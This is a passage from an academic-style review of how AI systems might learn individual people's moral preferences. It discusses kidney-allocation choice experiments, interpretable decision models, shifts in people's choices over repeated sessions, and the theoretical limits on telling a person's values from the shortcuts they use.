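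- **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** the same holds, but only for changes to features outside a chosen set ω. The features in ω are the context, and they can alter how much the others count.

The main theorem shows what each axiom contributes. Complementarity alone, for any list of patients that one could number, gives

H(x, y) = h_out(h(x) − h(y))

where h gives each patient a score and h_out turns the difference into a probability. This looks like a substantial result, but it rules out almost nothing. The proof gives every patient a different power of 2, so that each difference identifies the pair it came from, and h_out can then serve as a lookup table. Give Carla 1, David 2 and Elena 4. The differences are 1 between David and Carla, 2 between Elena and David, and 3 between Elena and Carla. If h_out favours the higher number at 1 and 2 but the lower number at 3, it reproduces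 the circle of preferences described earlier, with scores that mean nothing.

Weak transitivity and codomain span make the scores meaningful, because they require h_out to be a continuous, increasing S-shaped curve, σ, and the gaps between scores to add up. A person's preferences therefore can't run in a circle, with x usually picked over y, y over z, and z over x. If σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model and the person picks x over y 73% of the time and y over z 73% of the time, each pair's scores differ by 1. The scores of x and z then differ by 2, so the person must pick x over z 88% of the time.

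Noninteractive compositionality then splits the score into one part for each feature:

H(x, y) = σ( [h₁(x₁) − h₁(y₁)] + … + [hₙ(xₙ) − hₙ(yₙ)] )

Each hᵢ is the editing rule for feature i. If giving a patient ten more years of life creates a gap of 1 and giving them a dependent creates a gap of 2, doing both creates a gap of 3, and the person prefers the patient with both changes 95% of the time. Statisticians call this form a generalised additive model. If the weaker, conditional axiom replaces the noninteractive one, each hᵢ may also depend on the context features. The result is a decision tree that sorts patients by context, with a separate additive model at the end of each branch.

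The model is logistic regression if each hᵢ is a straight line, hᵢ(x) = wᵢx, and σ is the logistic curve. If σ is instead the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, the model is probit regression. A looser requirement is that each hᵢ be monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction. Cousins and colleagues assume monotonicity when they fit their models because a threshold is monotonic but not straight.

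They call their axioms strictly weaker than the classical ones and point out that weak transitivity does not presuppose a single underlying utility. That is true of weak transitivity alone, but together with complementarity and codomain span it implies a single score for each patient, as the classical models assumed.

Weak transitivity also excludes some people whose preferences are perfectly orderly. Suppose someone always chooses the patient with more life-years and tosses a coin if the patients are equal. They choose a 10-year patient over an 8-year patient with probability 1, and the 8-year patient over either a 9-year patient or a second 10-year patient with probability 0. The function f would have to return both a certain win (10 years against 9) and a coin toss (10 against 10) from the same inputs, 1 and 0, which no function can do. The proof includes a remark that weak transitivity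 is incompatible with predictions made with certainty. This matters little in practice, because a fitted model can spread the scores so far apart that its predictions are nearly certain.

### Tests on kidney choices

For real choices, Cousins and colleagues used data Boerstler and colleagues had collected over ten days. In Study One, 15 participants compared patients who differed in child dependents, decades of life to gain, alcoholic drinks per day and past serious violent crimes. In Study Two, 40 participants compared patients on the five features in the table at the start of this report. After dropping repeated comparisons and sessions with failed attention checks, the researchers had about 383 answers per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two.

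They also simulated five choosers, DM1 to DM5, using rules taken from the interviews. DM2, for example, gives priority to people with any dependents and uses the other features mainly to break ties, while DM5 tallies. Each answered 1,000 comparisons.

The researchers fitted every model to a random 70% of each real or simulated person's answers and measured its accuracy on the remaining 30%. They repeated this 20 times with different splits. For the real participants, the two-stage model could use one context feature, which the researchers selected by splitting the training answers again. One version of the two-stage model was trained with cross-entropy loss, which fits probabilities. The other was trained with hinge loss, which is meant only to put each choice on the correct side of the decision boundary by some margin.

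| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, cross-entropy | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Two-stage, hinge | .90 | .89 | .89 |
| Logistic regression | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Generalised additive model | .87 | .84 | .88 |
| Neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Random forest | .86 | .85 | .87 |
| Decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |

The two-stage model and logistic regression are about equally accurate on data from real people. The difference of .01 in Study Two equals one answer in a test set of about 99, and accuracy varied between participants with a standard deviation of .05. Cousins and colleagues describe the two models as comparable for every participant.

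This might mean that few participants used shortcuts, but even if many had, the data could hardly have shown it. Almost every feature took only three values, so the graph of an editing rule could differ from a straight line only by bending at the middle value. Logistic regression can also reproduce some shortcuts exactly. With steeply unequal weights, it makes the same choices as the prominent-feature rule. For the four features in Study One, each with three values, weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 per step are enough.

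Many of the comparisons were also easy. If patients' features vary independently and evenly, then in 31 of every 81 random pairs, or 38%, no two features favour different patients, so any sensible rule gives the same answer. The repeated comparisons that the researchers removed included the controversial ones. They had a good reason, since the models assume a random mix of patients, but the removal excluded some of the questions on which different rules disagree.

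On the simulated choosers, the two-stage model did outperform logistic regression, .89 against .85. However, the generalised additive model reached .88, and the theorem shows that the two-stage model is a generalised additive model when there is no context feature. Most of the gain over logistic regression therefore seems to come from fitting curves instead of straight lines. The generalised additive model did worse on the real data, perhaps because its smooth curves were allowed to change direction. With training sets of 10 to 100 comparisons, the two-stage model also needed fewer answers than the alternatives to reach high accuracy, most clearly for the simulated choosers. This matters when each answer takes a person some effort.

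### A known rule and an unknown one

DM1 gives one point each for more life-years, any dependents, and more than six years of waiting, as in the earlier example. It then adds random noise to the difference in points and chooses whoever is ahead. The fitted editing rule for dependents jumps between zero and one dependent, and the rule for waiting time rises after six years, so the model recovers both thresholds. Neither threshold is easy to see in the logistic regression or the decision tree.

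Accuracy for DM1 was .76 for the two-stage model, .74 for logistic regression and .68 for the tree. These figures look low only because DM1's choices are noisy. When two patients are one point apart, the noise reverses the choice 16% of the time. If half of all patients had dependents and half had waited more than six years, even a model that used the exact rule would predict about 80% of choices correctly.

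The model can only approximate DM1's life-years rule, which gives one point to whichever patient has more life-years, by any margin. A patient with 11 years gets one point against a patient with 10, and a patient with 12 gets one against a patient with 11. If these points were differences between the patients' individual scores, 12 years would have to beat 10 by two points, but DM1 still gives one. So even in the paper's main demonstration, one of the three rules lies outside the fitted class.

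P4 was a real participant in Study One, so P4's true decision rule is unknown. According to the fitted model, dependents and drinking mattered most to P4, and past crimes hardly mattered. Going from no dependents to one counted for much more than going from one to two, which is roughly a threshold rule. Life gained from the transplant mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The fitted model also had thresholds for life gained and drinking in some contexts.

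| Model of P4 | Accuracy | What it brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | .78 | All of the above |
| Logistic regression | .76 | The importance of dependents and drinking, and the unimportance of crimes |
| Decision tree | .70 | The importance of dependents and drinking, the near-threshold for dependents, and the link between dependents and life gained |

According to the two-stage model, if two patients both have children and drink equally, P4 does not care whether the transplant gives one of them ten years and the other thirty. P4 might agree, believing that a parent has a claim on the kidney whatever the prognosis, or might be startled. The best argument for models of this kind is that they give researchers questions like this to ask P4. A logistic regression would never have prompted this one, because it gives life gained the same weight for every patient.

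It is too early to conclude that P4 reasons this way. The two-stage model's lead over logistic regression is about two answers in an average test set of 115. With one context feature, the two-stage model has 20 parameters and logistic regression has four, so it can more easily fit noise, although the monotonicity requirement and a small penalty for differences between contexts limit this. A simple check would be to split P4's answers randomly in half, fit the model to each half, and see whether the thresholds match.

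### Whether the models are faithful

Recovering DM1's thresholds shows that the method can find a threshold where one exists, but not that P4 used one. A person who gives priority to anyone with children can give the same answers as a person who counts every dependent but cares much less about a second dependent than the first. The fitted editing rule would then be the same for both people.

The combining stage has the same problem. Although the general scheme allows several combining rules, the fitted models always add up the edited points. Cousins and colleagues call this step tallying, but the points can be any size, so the result is a weighted sum of edited features. If someone stops at the most important feature on which the patients differ, the model will predict their choices correctly but misrepresent their reasoning as adding up all the features with steeply unequal weights.

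To tell such people apart, researchers need evidence other than choices. They could record which facts a person looks at and in what order, as Payne and colleagues did with their hidden boxes, or how long each answer takes. Only the drift-diffusion model used response times in the comparison. It treats a decision as evidence building up over time until it reaches a limit. It scored .89 in Study One and .88 in Study Two, about the same as the other models.

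Some shortcuts would show up in people's choices, but the fitted models cannot represent them. One is the difference cutoff, which several interviewees used. Suppose someone treats a gap of one decade of life as a tie but counts a gap of two. To reproduce the ties, the model must give equal points to one and two decades, and to two and three decades. One and three decades then also get equal points, so the model ignores the two-decade gap that matters to the person. The fitted model ends up with a compromise that is wrong about both kinds of gap. Taboo trade-offs cause a similar problem when an option counts as taboo against some alternatives but not others.

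Real tallying fails for the same reason as DM1's point for life-years. DM5, which only tallies, was the only simulated chooser for which the two-stage model did not beat both logistic regression and the neural network. This exception is awkward because tallying was one of the two heuristics the paper used to motivate the new model class.

A modest change would bring both shortcuts in. Instead of subtracting the edited values and adding up the differences, the model could pass each difference through a further function φ before adding:

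H(x, y) = σ( φ₁(h₁(x₁) − h₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(hₙ(xₙ) − hₙ(yₙ)) )

If φ is zero for small differences, the person ignores them. If φ is +1 for any lead and −1 for any deficit, the person tallies. If φ leaves the difference unchanged, the formula is the one Cousins and colleagues fitted. Models of this form, called additive difference models, go back to Tversky's 1969 paper reporting circular preferences.

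A model that permits circular preferences does not give each patient a single score. With 20 patients on a list there are 190 pairs, and the model may need a separate answer for each. A model that scores each patient covers all 190 pairs with 19 numbers, since one score can be fixed at zero, and it always produces a ranking. A hospital needs a ranking, so it has a reason to prefer the scoring model even if nobody quite thinks that way.

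Cousins and colleagues partly accept this. They say that their axioms describe an ideal process that a person would prefer to follow or thinks one should follow, and that real choices sometimes depart from it by being circular or depending on the order of presentation. They ask whether excluding such departures aligns an AI system with the process people use or with an idealised version of it, and answer that both have merit. This position is reasonable, but it weakens the meaning of "faithful", because removing a person's inconsistencies may bring a model closer to what the person would endorse while taking it further from how the person decided.

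They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether users understand or trust the fitted models. They argue for pursuing faithfulness anyway because it matters more in some settings than in others. A system that recommends films may only need to predict. Kidney allocation has no correct answers, so people can validate a model only by examining how it reaches its decisions. People also expect reasons from anyone who makes moral decisions for them.

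*Position*, a 2026 paper calling for AI alignment methods that mirror human reasoning, reports a survey in which many users rated such a match "essential" when the AI's reasons were important to them. This is evidence of demand for such methods, but the demand would also make an unfaithful model more troubling. People might rely on the model's account of their reasons because it is easy to read.

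### Finding what a simple model misses

Cousins and colleagues chose their model class from a list of known shortcuts. Another approach is to start with a very flexible model, which needs no such list, and then try to find out what it has learned.

Decision trees and neural networks are the usual candidates. A tree handles thresholds well but weighted sums badly. To add up dependents and life-years, it has to split the patients into smaller and smaller groups, and a few hundred answers leave little data for each group. That probably explains why trees came last or nearly last in the kidney tests. A neural network can represent almost any rule, including one that ignores small gaps, but inspecting its thousands of internal weights does not show which rule it has learned.

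Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, use the network as a guide and keep the simple model as the product. Researchers often improve a model by looking at its largest errors. In a large data set many of those errors are noise. If y is the recorded choice, f the true pattern and g the simple model, then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + variance of the noise

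Only the first term on the right shows what the simple model lacks. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compare the simple model with a neural network's predictions rather than with the raw data. Once the network's predictions are closer to the truth than the data are, their differences from the simple model's predictions better show what that model is missing. The name refers to errors one should regret because the choice was predictable and the simple model still got it wrong.

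They tried this on about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, the self-driving car survey. Their simple model gave each type of character a weight and added penalties for swerving and for pedestrians who cross illegally. Its largest error against the raw data concerned a choice between four people and four pets, in which 99.4% of 649 respondents had apparently let the people die. In 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% did so. The network predicted 17% for the odd case and the simple model 12%, so there was nothing to fix. (Agrawal and colleagues call this noise, but chance alone could not move 649 answers that far, so a recording fault seems more likely.)

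The simple model's largest disagreements with the network made more sense. Many involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally, where the car had to swerve to save the person. In one such dilemma, 30% of respondents let the car hit the person. The network predicted 27%. The simple model predicted 70% because its two penalties together outweighed the difference between a human and an animal. The researchers added a principle that humans come before animals, regardless of the crossing signal. They repeated the process, adding principles about age, sex and other contrasts, and later combinations of these.

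| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Character weights only | .719 |
| Weights and two penalties | .756 |
| After four rounds of revision | .768 |
| Neural network | .768 |
| Best possible, given how much people disagreed | .804 |

The revised model matched the network's performance and remained readable. The improvement of .012 is hardly larger than the differences in the kidney study, but here it corresponds to tens of thousands of held-out decisions, so chance cannot explain it.

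Agrawal and colleagues then tested three of the patterns on new participants, with preregistered predictions. In one test, people chose between a child and an old person, and then between the same two with another adult added to each side. In an additive model, the extra adults cancel out. The Moral Machine data suggested that they would not cancel if the children's side was crossing illegally, perhaps because people excuse a child who is alone but not one with an adult. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and the researchers found no difference in seven of the eight cases where they expected none. Noninteractive compositionality clearly fails here, but the claims about P4 have not been tested in this way.

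The method has two drawbacks for learning one person's values. It works only if the network predicts better than the simple model, which happened in the Moral Machine data only with large samples. In the kidney data, the neural network scored .89 and .86, below logistic regression's .90 and .89. Pooling everyone's answers would give the network more data, but it can hide the shortcuts the method is meant to detect. If people's cutoffs for waiting time are spread evenly between zero and ten years, the share of people who give a patient credit rises steadily with each year waited, so the pooled data would fit a straight line even though each person used a threshold.

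Newer work tries to remove the need for so much data. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) replace the specially trained network with Centaur, a model already trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. They also replace the researcher who studies the errors with a language model, which reads the simple model's code and the choices it got wrong, then writes a new version. Participants judged which of two products was better from the approval or disapproval of four experts, whose reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. The program started from take-the-best, equal weights or a weighted sum. After five rounds, the best of the resulting models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Many of them gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which places them between take-the-best and a weighted sum.

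These judgments had right answers, and nobody has shown that Centaur can predict one person's moral choices well enough to serve the same purpose for moral judgments. The code also illustrates how little choices reveal about process, because it implements take-the-best as a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

### When one comparison is too small

All of these models try to explain single comparisons. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that some of what people care about does not show up in single comparisons. They regard the work of Cousins and colleagues as complementary to their own, and their model includes it as a restricted case.

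In their model, a person has several priorities, each of which ranks whole decision rules. Some priorities, such as saving the most life-years, can be applied to each pair of patients separately, because what happens to everyone else doesn't change which patient ranks higher. Others depend on the rule as a whole. For example, someone might accept that a parent should get this kidney but object to a policy under which childless patients nearly always lose. What that objection implies for one pair depends on how the rule treats all the other pairs, so the person has to set it aside or guess when choosing between two patients. Flanigan and Si show that the most extreme priorities of this kind have no effect on pairwise choices, so no editing rule, however flexible, could recover them.

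They also distinguish two states that the axioms above both represent as a probability of one half, H(x, y) = 0.5. A person may be indifferent because the patients don't differ in any important way, or torn because strong priorities favor different patients. A person who must choose anyway may rely on their top priority, some bias or chance. In simulations, when people resolved their indecision differently from how the learner assumed they would, it learned much less accurately by some measures and slightly less accurately by others.

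They propose letting people say that they cannot decide. In the simulations, a learner that used these reports needed considerably fewer questions, even when people did not say whether they were torn or indifferent. An answer of "I can't decide" indicates that the person values the two patients about equally or feels torn between them, while a forced choice may reflect only the shortcut that the person took to answer the question.

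## How shortcuts change as people repeat their choices

The models described so far assume that a person decides in the same way throughout. Learning a person's values requires many answers, often collected over several days, so the learned model can be wrong if the person starts deciding differently along the way. Two studies of choices about who should receive a kidney tested this assumption by repeatedly showing people the same pairs of patients. People often changed their answers to hard pairs, and some seem to have relied on fewer features as the sessions went on.

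### The same pair on different days

Boerstler and colleagues ran the smaller study. In their second survey, 52 participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three uncontroversial repeated pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. All but five participants changed an answer at least once.

Carelessness explains little of this. People saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back to change the choice in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual ones. When one patient had an elderly dependent and the other would gain twice as many life-years, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain this either. In one uncontroversial pair, the patients differed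 on all five features, but people almost always chose the patient favoured by four of the five.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person chose the same patient. In the second survey, the models agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs. Each model learned from only about 60 answers, which could lower agreement. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated a chooser who always followed the prominent-feature rule. Even this chooser's models agreed only 88.6% of the time, so more than half of the apparent change could come from the method.

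The remaining nine percentage points need not reflect a change of rule. A real person following a fixed rule makes some errors, which the invented chooser did not, and those errors also make the session models differ.

### A larger test

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), used a similar design with many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, and the results describe only them. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and the sessions were about two days apart. The patients had eight features. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a new order each time. The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) lists them, including this easy pair and this hard one:

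| | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Life-years to gain | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | morbidly obese | normal | normal | underweight |
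| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

In the easy pair, only life-years favour A. In the hard pair, four features favour each patient.

Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their usual answer. Someone who picks A in eight out of ten showings has a response stability of 80%. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Someone who tossed a coin at each of ten showings would depart from their usual answer about 38% of the time, which is below 50% because the usual answer is whichever one came up more often. On the least stable pairs, then, people were about halfway between perfect consistency and coin-tossing.

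Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more when their estimated scores for the two patients were close, when their decisions seemed to draw on many features, and when they took longer. They conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The link with close scores doesn't support this conclusion, because the Bradley-Terry model also predicts more random errors when scores are close. Their evidence for the link is better than the earlier study's, though, because they estimated each person's scores only from pairs that were not repeated.

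### Fewer features over time

To find out whether people changed how they decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions choose between the patients in 10,000 random pairs. Their measure of model stability corrects for agreement by luck:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

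If two models agree on 80% of the pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the stability is 0.6.

Another measure, model entropy, shows how widely a person's decisions spread over the features. If pₖ is feature k's share of the total influence on the model's predictions, then

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₈ ln p₈)

The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the influence, 0.69 if two features share it equally, and 2.08 if all eight do. A person whose entropy falls from session to session may be moving towards the prominent-feature rule.

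The models from two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). The effect is small, but it is better evidence of real change than the overall level of disagreement, because random errors alone would produce as much disagreement between sessions two days apart as between sessions eight days apart.

Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median of each stability measure, which gave four groups.

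| Group | People | Use of features across the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Few at the start, fewer later |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | More at the start, fewer later |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Many throughout |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Most of all, with changing weights |

In both groups with stable answers, entropy fell over the sessions (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19) and the most important feature gained influence. Keswani and colleagues had assumed in their simulations of active learning that some people start by weighing every feature and later rely on one. The new data suggest that some real people move in that direction, though less abruptly.

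Entropy is an imperfect measure of how many features a person uses, because random answers raise it too. Someone who tossed a coin for all 60 comparisons would get small, accidental weights on all eight features, and so a high entropy. The people with unstable answers may therefore have used fewer features than their entropy suggests. Likewise, entropy may have fallen in the other two groups partly because people made fewer slips as they got used to the task.

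The evidence that the largest group kept changing its weights has a similar weakness. Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the amount of change in this group. But they measured change as a running total of the squared differences between consecutive sessions, which can never fall and would rise even if people answered at random.

### How well a learner can predict these people

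Prediction errors give firmer evidence that some people in the largest group really changed. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network with the Bradley-Terry formula on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and model were both unstable than for people whose answers and model were both stable. No learner could close this gap completely, because reversals without a pattern can't be predicted.

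The researchers also trained a network on a single session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable group, the network trained on the first session became less accurate over time. Its error rate, based on the fitted trend, rose from about 27% ten comparisons after training to 31% after 240 comparisons. For the most stable group, it rose from about 15% to 17%. A person with a fixed rule and random errors would be equally hard to predict throughout, so the rise suggests that people's rules changed. In the least stable group, the rise was also significant for networks trained on the third and fourth sessions, but not quite for those trained on the second.

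A version of the language model GPT-2, trained on half of the answers pooled across all participants, made more errors in every group than the personal networks did. Surprisingly, it did slightly worse on the most stable people than on the two groups that were stable on only one measure. This may be because someone who relies on one or two features is easy to predict from their own answers but hard to predict from the answers of others, who may rely on different features.

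### Rules people pick up during a task

Experiments on moral learning show that a task can quickly change how people choose. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two groups of hostages to save. A picture showed each group as the face of a die, with the hostages drawn inside the dots. The groups were always the same size, but one die had more dots. After each choice, the researchers told some participants that saving the group with fewer dots was "correct" and told others that saving the group with more dots was "correct". They gave a control group no feedback.

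After 30 choices, the trained participants mostly kept to their rule for another 20 without feedback. In a second experiment, one group of hostages became larger than the other in those last 20 choices. When following the rule meant saving the smaller group, participants still saved the larger one about two thirds of the time, a result Kusev and colleagues emphasise. But untrained participants saved the larger group 85% to 89% of the time, so half an hour or less of arbitrary feedback had made people about 20 percentage points less likely to save more lives. Participants who had learned the rule better abandoned it less often.

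The control group is closer to the kidney surveys, which also gave no feedback. In the first experiment, its members chose the die with more dots about two thirds of the time, although this saved no more people. Those who leaned strongly one way in the first 30 choices also did so in the next 20 (a correlation of 0.88). People can evidently form a steady habit without a moral reason for it, at least when the options don't otherwise differ.

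Change during a task can also be a reasonable response to experience. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave people 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule conflicted with weighing costs and benefits. Participants saw the outcome of each decision. In the first experiment, the share of cost-benefit choices rose from 52% to 68% among people for whom those choices always turned out well, and fell from 56% to 44% among people for whom following the rule always turned out well.

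In a later experiment, Maier and colleagues tested participants again after about two hours, in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers. Those who had learned about the two ways of deciding, not just about acting or holding back, still differed in their moral convictions and their donations to charity. They had a good reason to change their approach, even though the experimenters had fixed the outcomes in advance. Participants in the kidney surveys never saw what happened to the patients, so any learning there had to come from thinking about the choices themselves.

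### Fatigue or a settled view

Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with stable answers used fewer features over time. One is mental fatigue, which leads people to save effort by looking only at what matters most to them. The other is that people work out what they think by making choices. They may start with a complicated view and simplify it as they discover which features they care about, as Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely suggested in their 1999 work on how preferences become stable.

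A learner should rely on different answers depending on which of these explanations is right. Suppose that in the first session someone gives a patient 1 point per dependent and 0.2 per life-year, and that by the fifth session they go by life-years alone. One patient has three dependents and 10 life-years to gain, and another has no dependents and 15 life-years to gain. The person picks the first patient at the start, by 5 points to 3, and the second patient at the end. The learner should rely on the early answers if the person was tired by the end, and on the late ones if they had made up their mind. If it pools all the sessions, it will find weights in between, which may not match how the person chose in any session.

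Some methods give recent answers more weight. This helps if the person's view has settled, but it makes the error worse if they are tired. Methods built to withstand random noise don't solve the problem either, because a steady drift towards one feature is not random.

The choices don't show which explanation is right, because under both, the most important feature would gain influence while the others lost it. Response times wouldn't settle it either, because people answer quickly both when they are tired and when they know what they think. Ordinary tiredness should wear off in the two days between sessions, which is weak evidence against fatigue. But boredom with the whole study could last, and a learner should discount its effects too.

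Participants' self-reports are only slightly more helpful. After the fifth session, the researchers asked them to rate how much each feature had influenced their choices. People with stable answers tended to name more features than their fitted models used. They may still have cared about features they no longer checked, which would suggest fatigue. However, the difference between the groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and two other comparisons of self-reports with choices showed no such difference. People may also feel awkward telling a researcher that a patient's children or criminal record made no difference to them.

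Even a settled view may deserve less deference than it seems to if it formed the way the dice habits did. A person who has used life-years to decide 200 comparisons may have concluded that life-years matter most, or may have started using them for convenience and never stopped.

The study also covers a narrow range of people and circumstances. The five sessions took a little over eight days on average, long enough for people to get bored but too short for most of the experiences that change their values, such as having a child or watching a relative wait for a transplant. The participants were laypeople deciding about fictional patients. A transplant doctor may have settled on a method years ago, and has more reason than they do to keep checking every fact. The 404 people who kept coming back were probably more patient than the thousand or so who dropped out or failed the checks, so fatigue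 may be more common in ordinary surveys than in this one.

Keswani and colleagues suggest two further explanations for why some people kept using many features and changing their answers. These people may not have formed their views yet, so researchers should keep asking and learn from the later answers. Or they may prefer to think through each case afresh because so much is at stake. A learner could then follow their current answers and show them where they have contradicted themselves.

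## Telling a value from a shortcut

Two people can make identical choices for different reasons, and a machine that decides for them may need to treat them differently. Suppose Nora and Omar both give a patient one point per life-year and 8 points for having any dependents, however many. Nora does this because she thinks a parent's death is as grave for a family with one child as for a family with two, the reason one of the kidney interviewees gave. Omar thinks each dependent is worth 4 life-years, but counting tires him, so he checks only whether a patient has any dependents and then assumes there are two.

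Suppose a machine that never tires has to choose for them between two patients. One has five dependents and would gain 10 life-years, and the other has one dependent and would gain 15.

| | Five dependents, 10 life-years | One dependent, 15 life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Score that Nora and Omar both use to choose | 18 | 23 |
| Score according to Nora's values | 18 | 23 |
| Score according to Omar's values | 30 | 19 |

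The machine should pick the patient with one dependent when deciding for Nora and the patient with five when deciding for Omar. Asking them about this pair would not help, because Omar would take his shortcut again and give Nora's answer. A richer model class would not help either, because a model that can represent thresholds would fit the same threshold to both.

### Why more choices do not help

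Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a set of values, R, together with a planner, p, which is whatever procedure turns those values into behaviour. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then

p(R) = π

They showed that a learner can't work out a person's values, R, even from complete knowledge of the person's behaviour, π. Any values fit the behaviour if the planner ignores them and produces π regardless. The machine can't guarantee a small loss either, because whatever it does, some set of values fits the person's behaviour and makes the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

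When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
- The person values doing exactly what they do in each situation, and always picks what they value most.
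- The person hates doing exactly what they do in each situation, and always picks what they value least.

A program for any of these explanations needs a description of the behaviour and a few more lines. No explanation that fits the behaviour can be much shorter, because anyone who knows the values and the planner can work out the behaviour. A sensible account of a person is longer because it also has to include where they go wrong and by how much. We can't even use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, since reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

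A learner that assumes people always choose what they value most mistakes every shortcut for a value. A preference for simpler explanations leads to the same error. Nora's explanation is shorter than Omar's, which needs both a true weight and a way of misapplying it, so the learner would mistake everyone like Omar for someone like Nora.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language. (The language has to be reasonable because one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character.) The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sensible explanations are much longer, which is a conjecture they support with examples. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and a full account of this bias would have to specify why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

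People nevertheless judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that nobody could have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake.

They also describe a poker hand in which knowing how a player made her decision would help reveal what she wanted. Alice holds a strong hand, which Bob can beat only with two particular cards, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same move. Someone who could read the program Alice was running would see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour, provided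 they knew what its variables stood for. Evidence about how a person decides can therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices, but someone still has to interpret that evidence.

### Supplying the missing assumption

The learner can start with a probability for each explanation, but its choice then depends on those starting probabilities. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to someone being like Nora and 30% to their being like Omar. A thousand answers would leave these probabilities unchanged, because each answer is equally likely under both explanations. Averaged over the two explanations, the patient with five dependents scores 21.6 and the patient with one scores 21.8, so the learner chooses the patient with one. If it had started at 68% for Nora, it would have chosen the patient with five.

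For some kinds of decision, fairly mild assumptions are enough to identify a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, where the learner tries to infer how a person trades off two kinds of mistake. A doctor who thinks that missing a disease is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient should treat whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20%. In clear cases, the doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home whatever their trade-off, so only doubtful cases reveal the cutoff. The paper shows that more uncertain decisions make preferences easier to identify, and that a learner can sometimes identify them exactly even when the person decides suboptimally. But the method recovers the trade-off that a person's decisions make, and Omar's decisions make the same trade-off as Nora's.

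In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built specific mistakes into the learner's model of people. These people may hold false beliefs or discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. They therefore plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

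In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person goes to a doughnut shop on two trips out of three. On the other trip, they take a long detour to reach a vegetarian café without passing a doughnut shop. A learner that allows only for random errors infers that this person prefers doughnuts. A second learner, which allows for temptation, gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. With so few judges, 54% is indistinguishable from an even split. The result also can't show that the second learner was right, because the judges were guessing too. Evans and colleagues used human judgment as the standard because they assumed people are good at such inferences in familiar settings, and they list finding another standard as a priority.

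The detour is informative because the walker takes a longer route to avoid temptation. Omar might do something similar, such as resting before a long session or asking someone to summarise the patients' families for him. A survey that only lets him choose between two patients gives him no way to do this.

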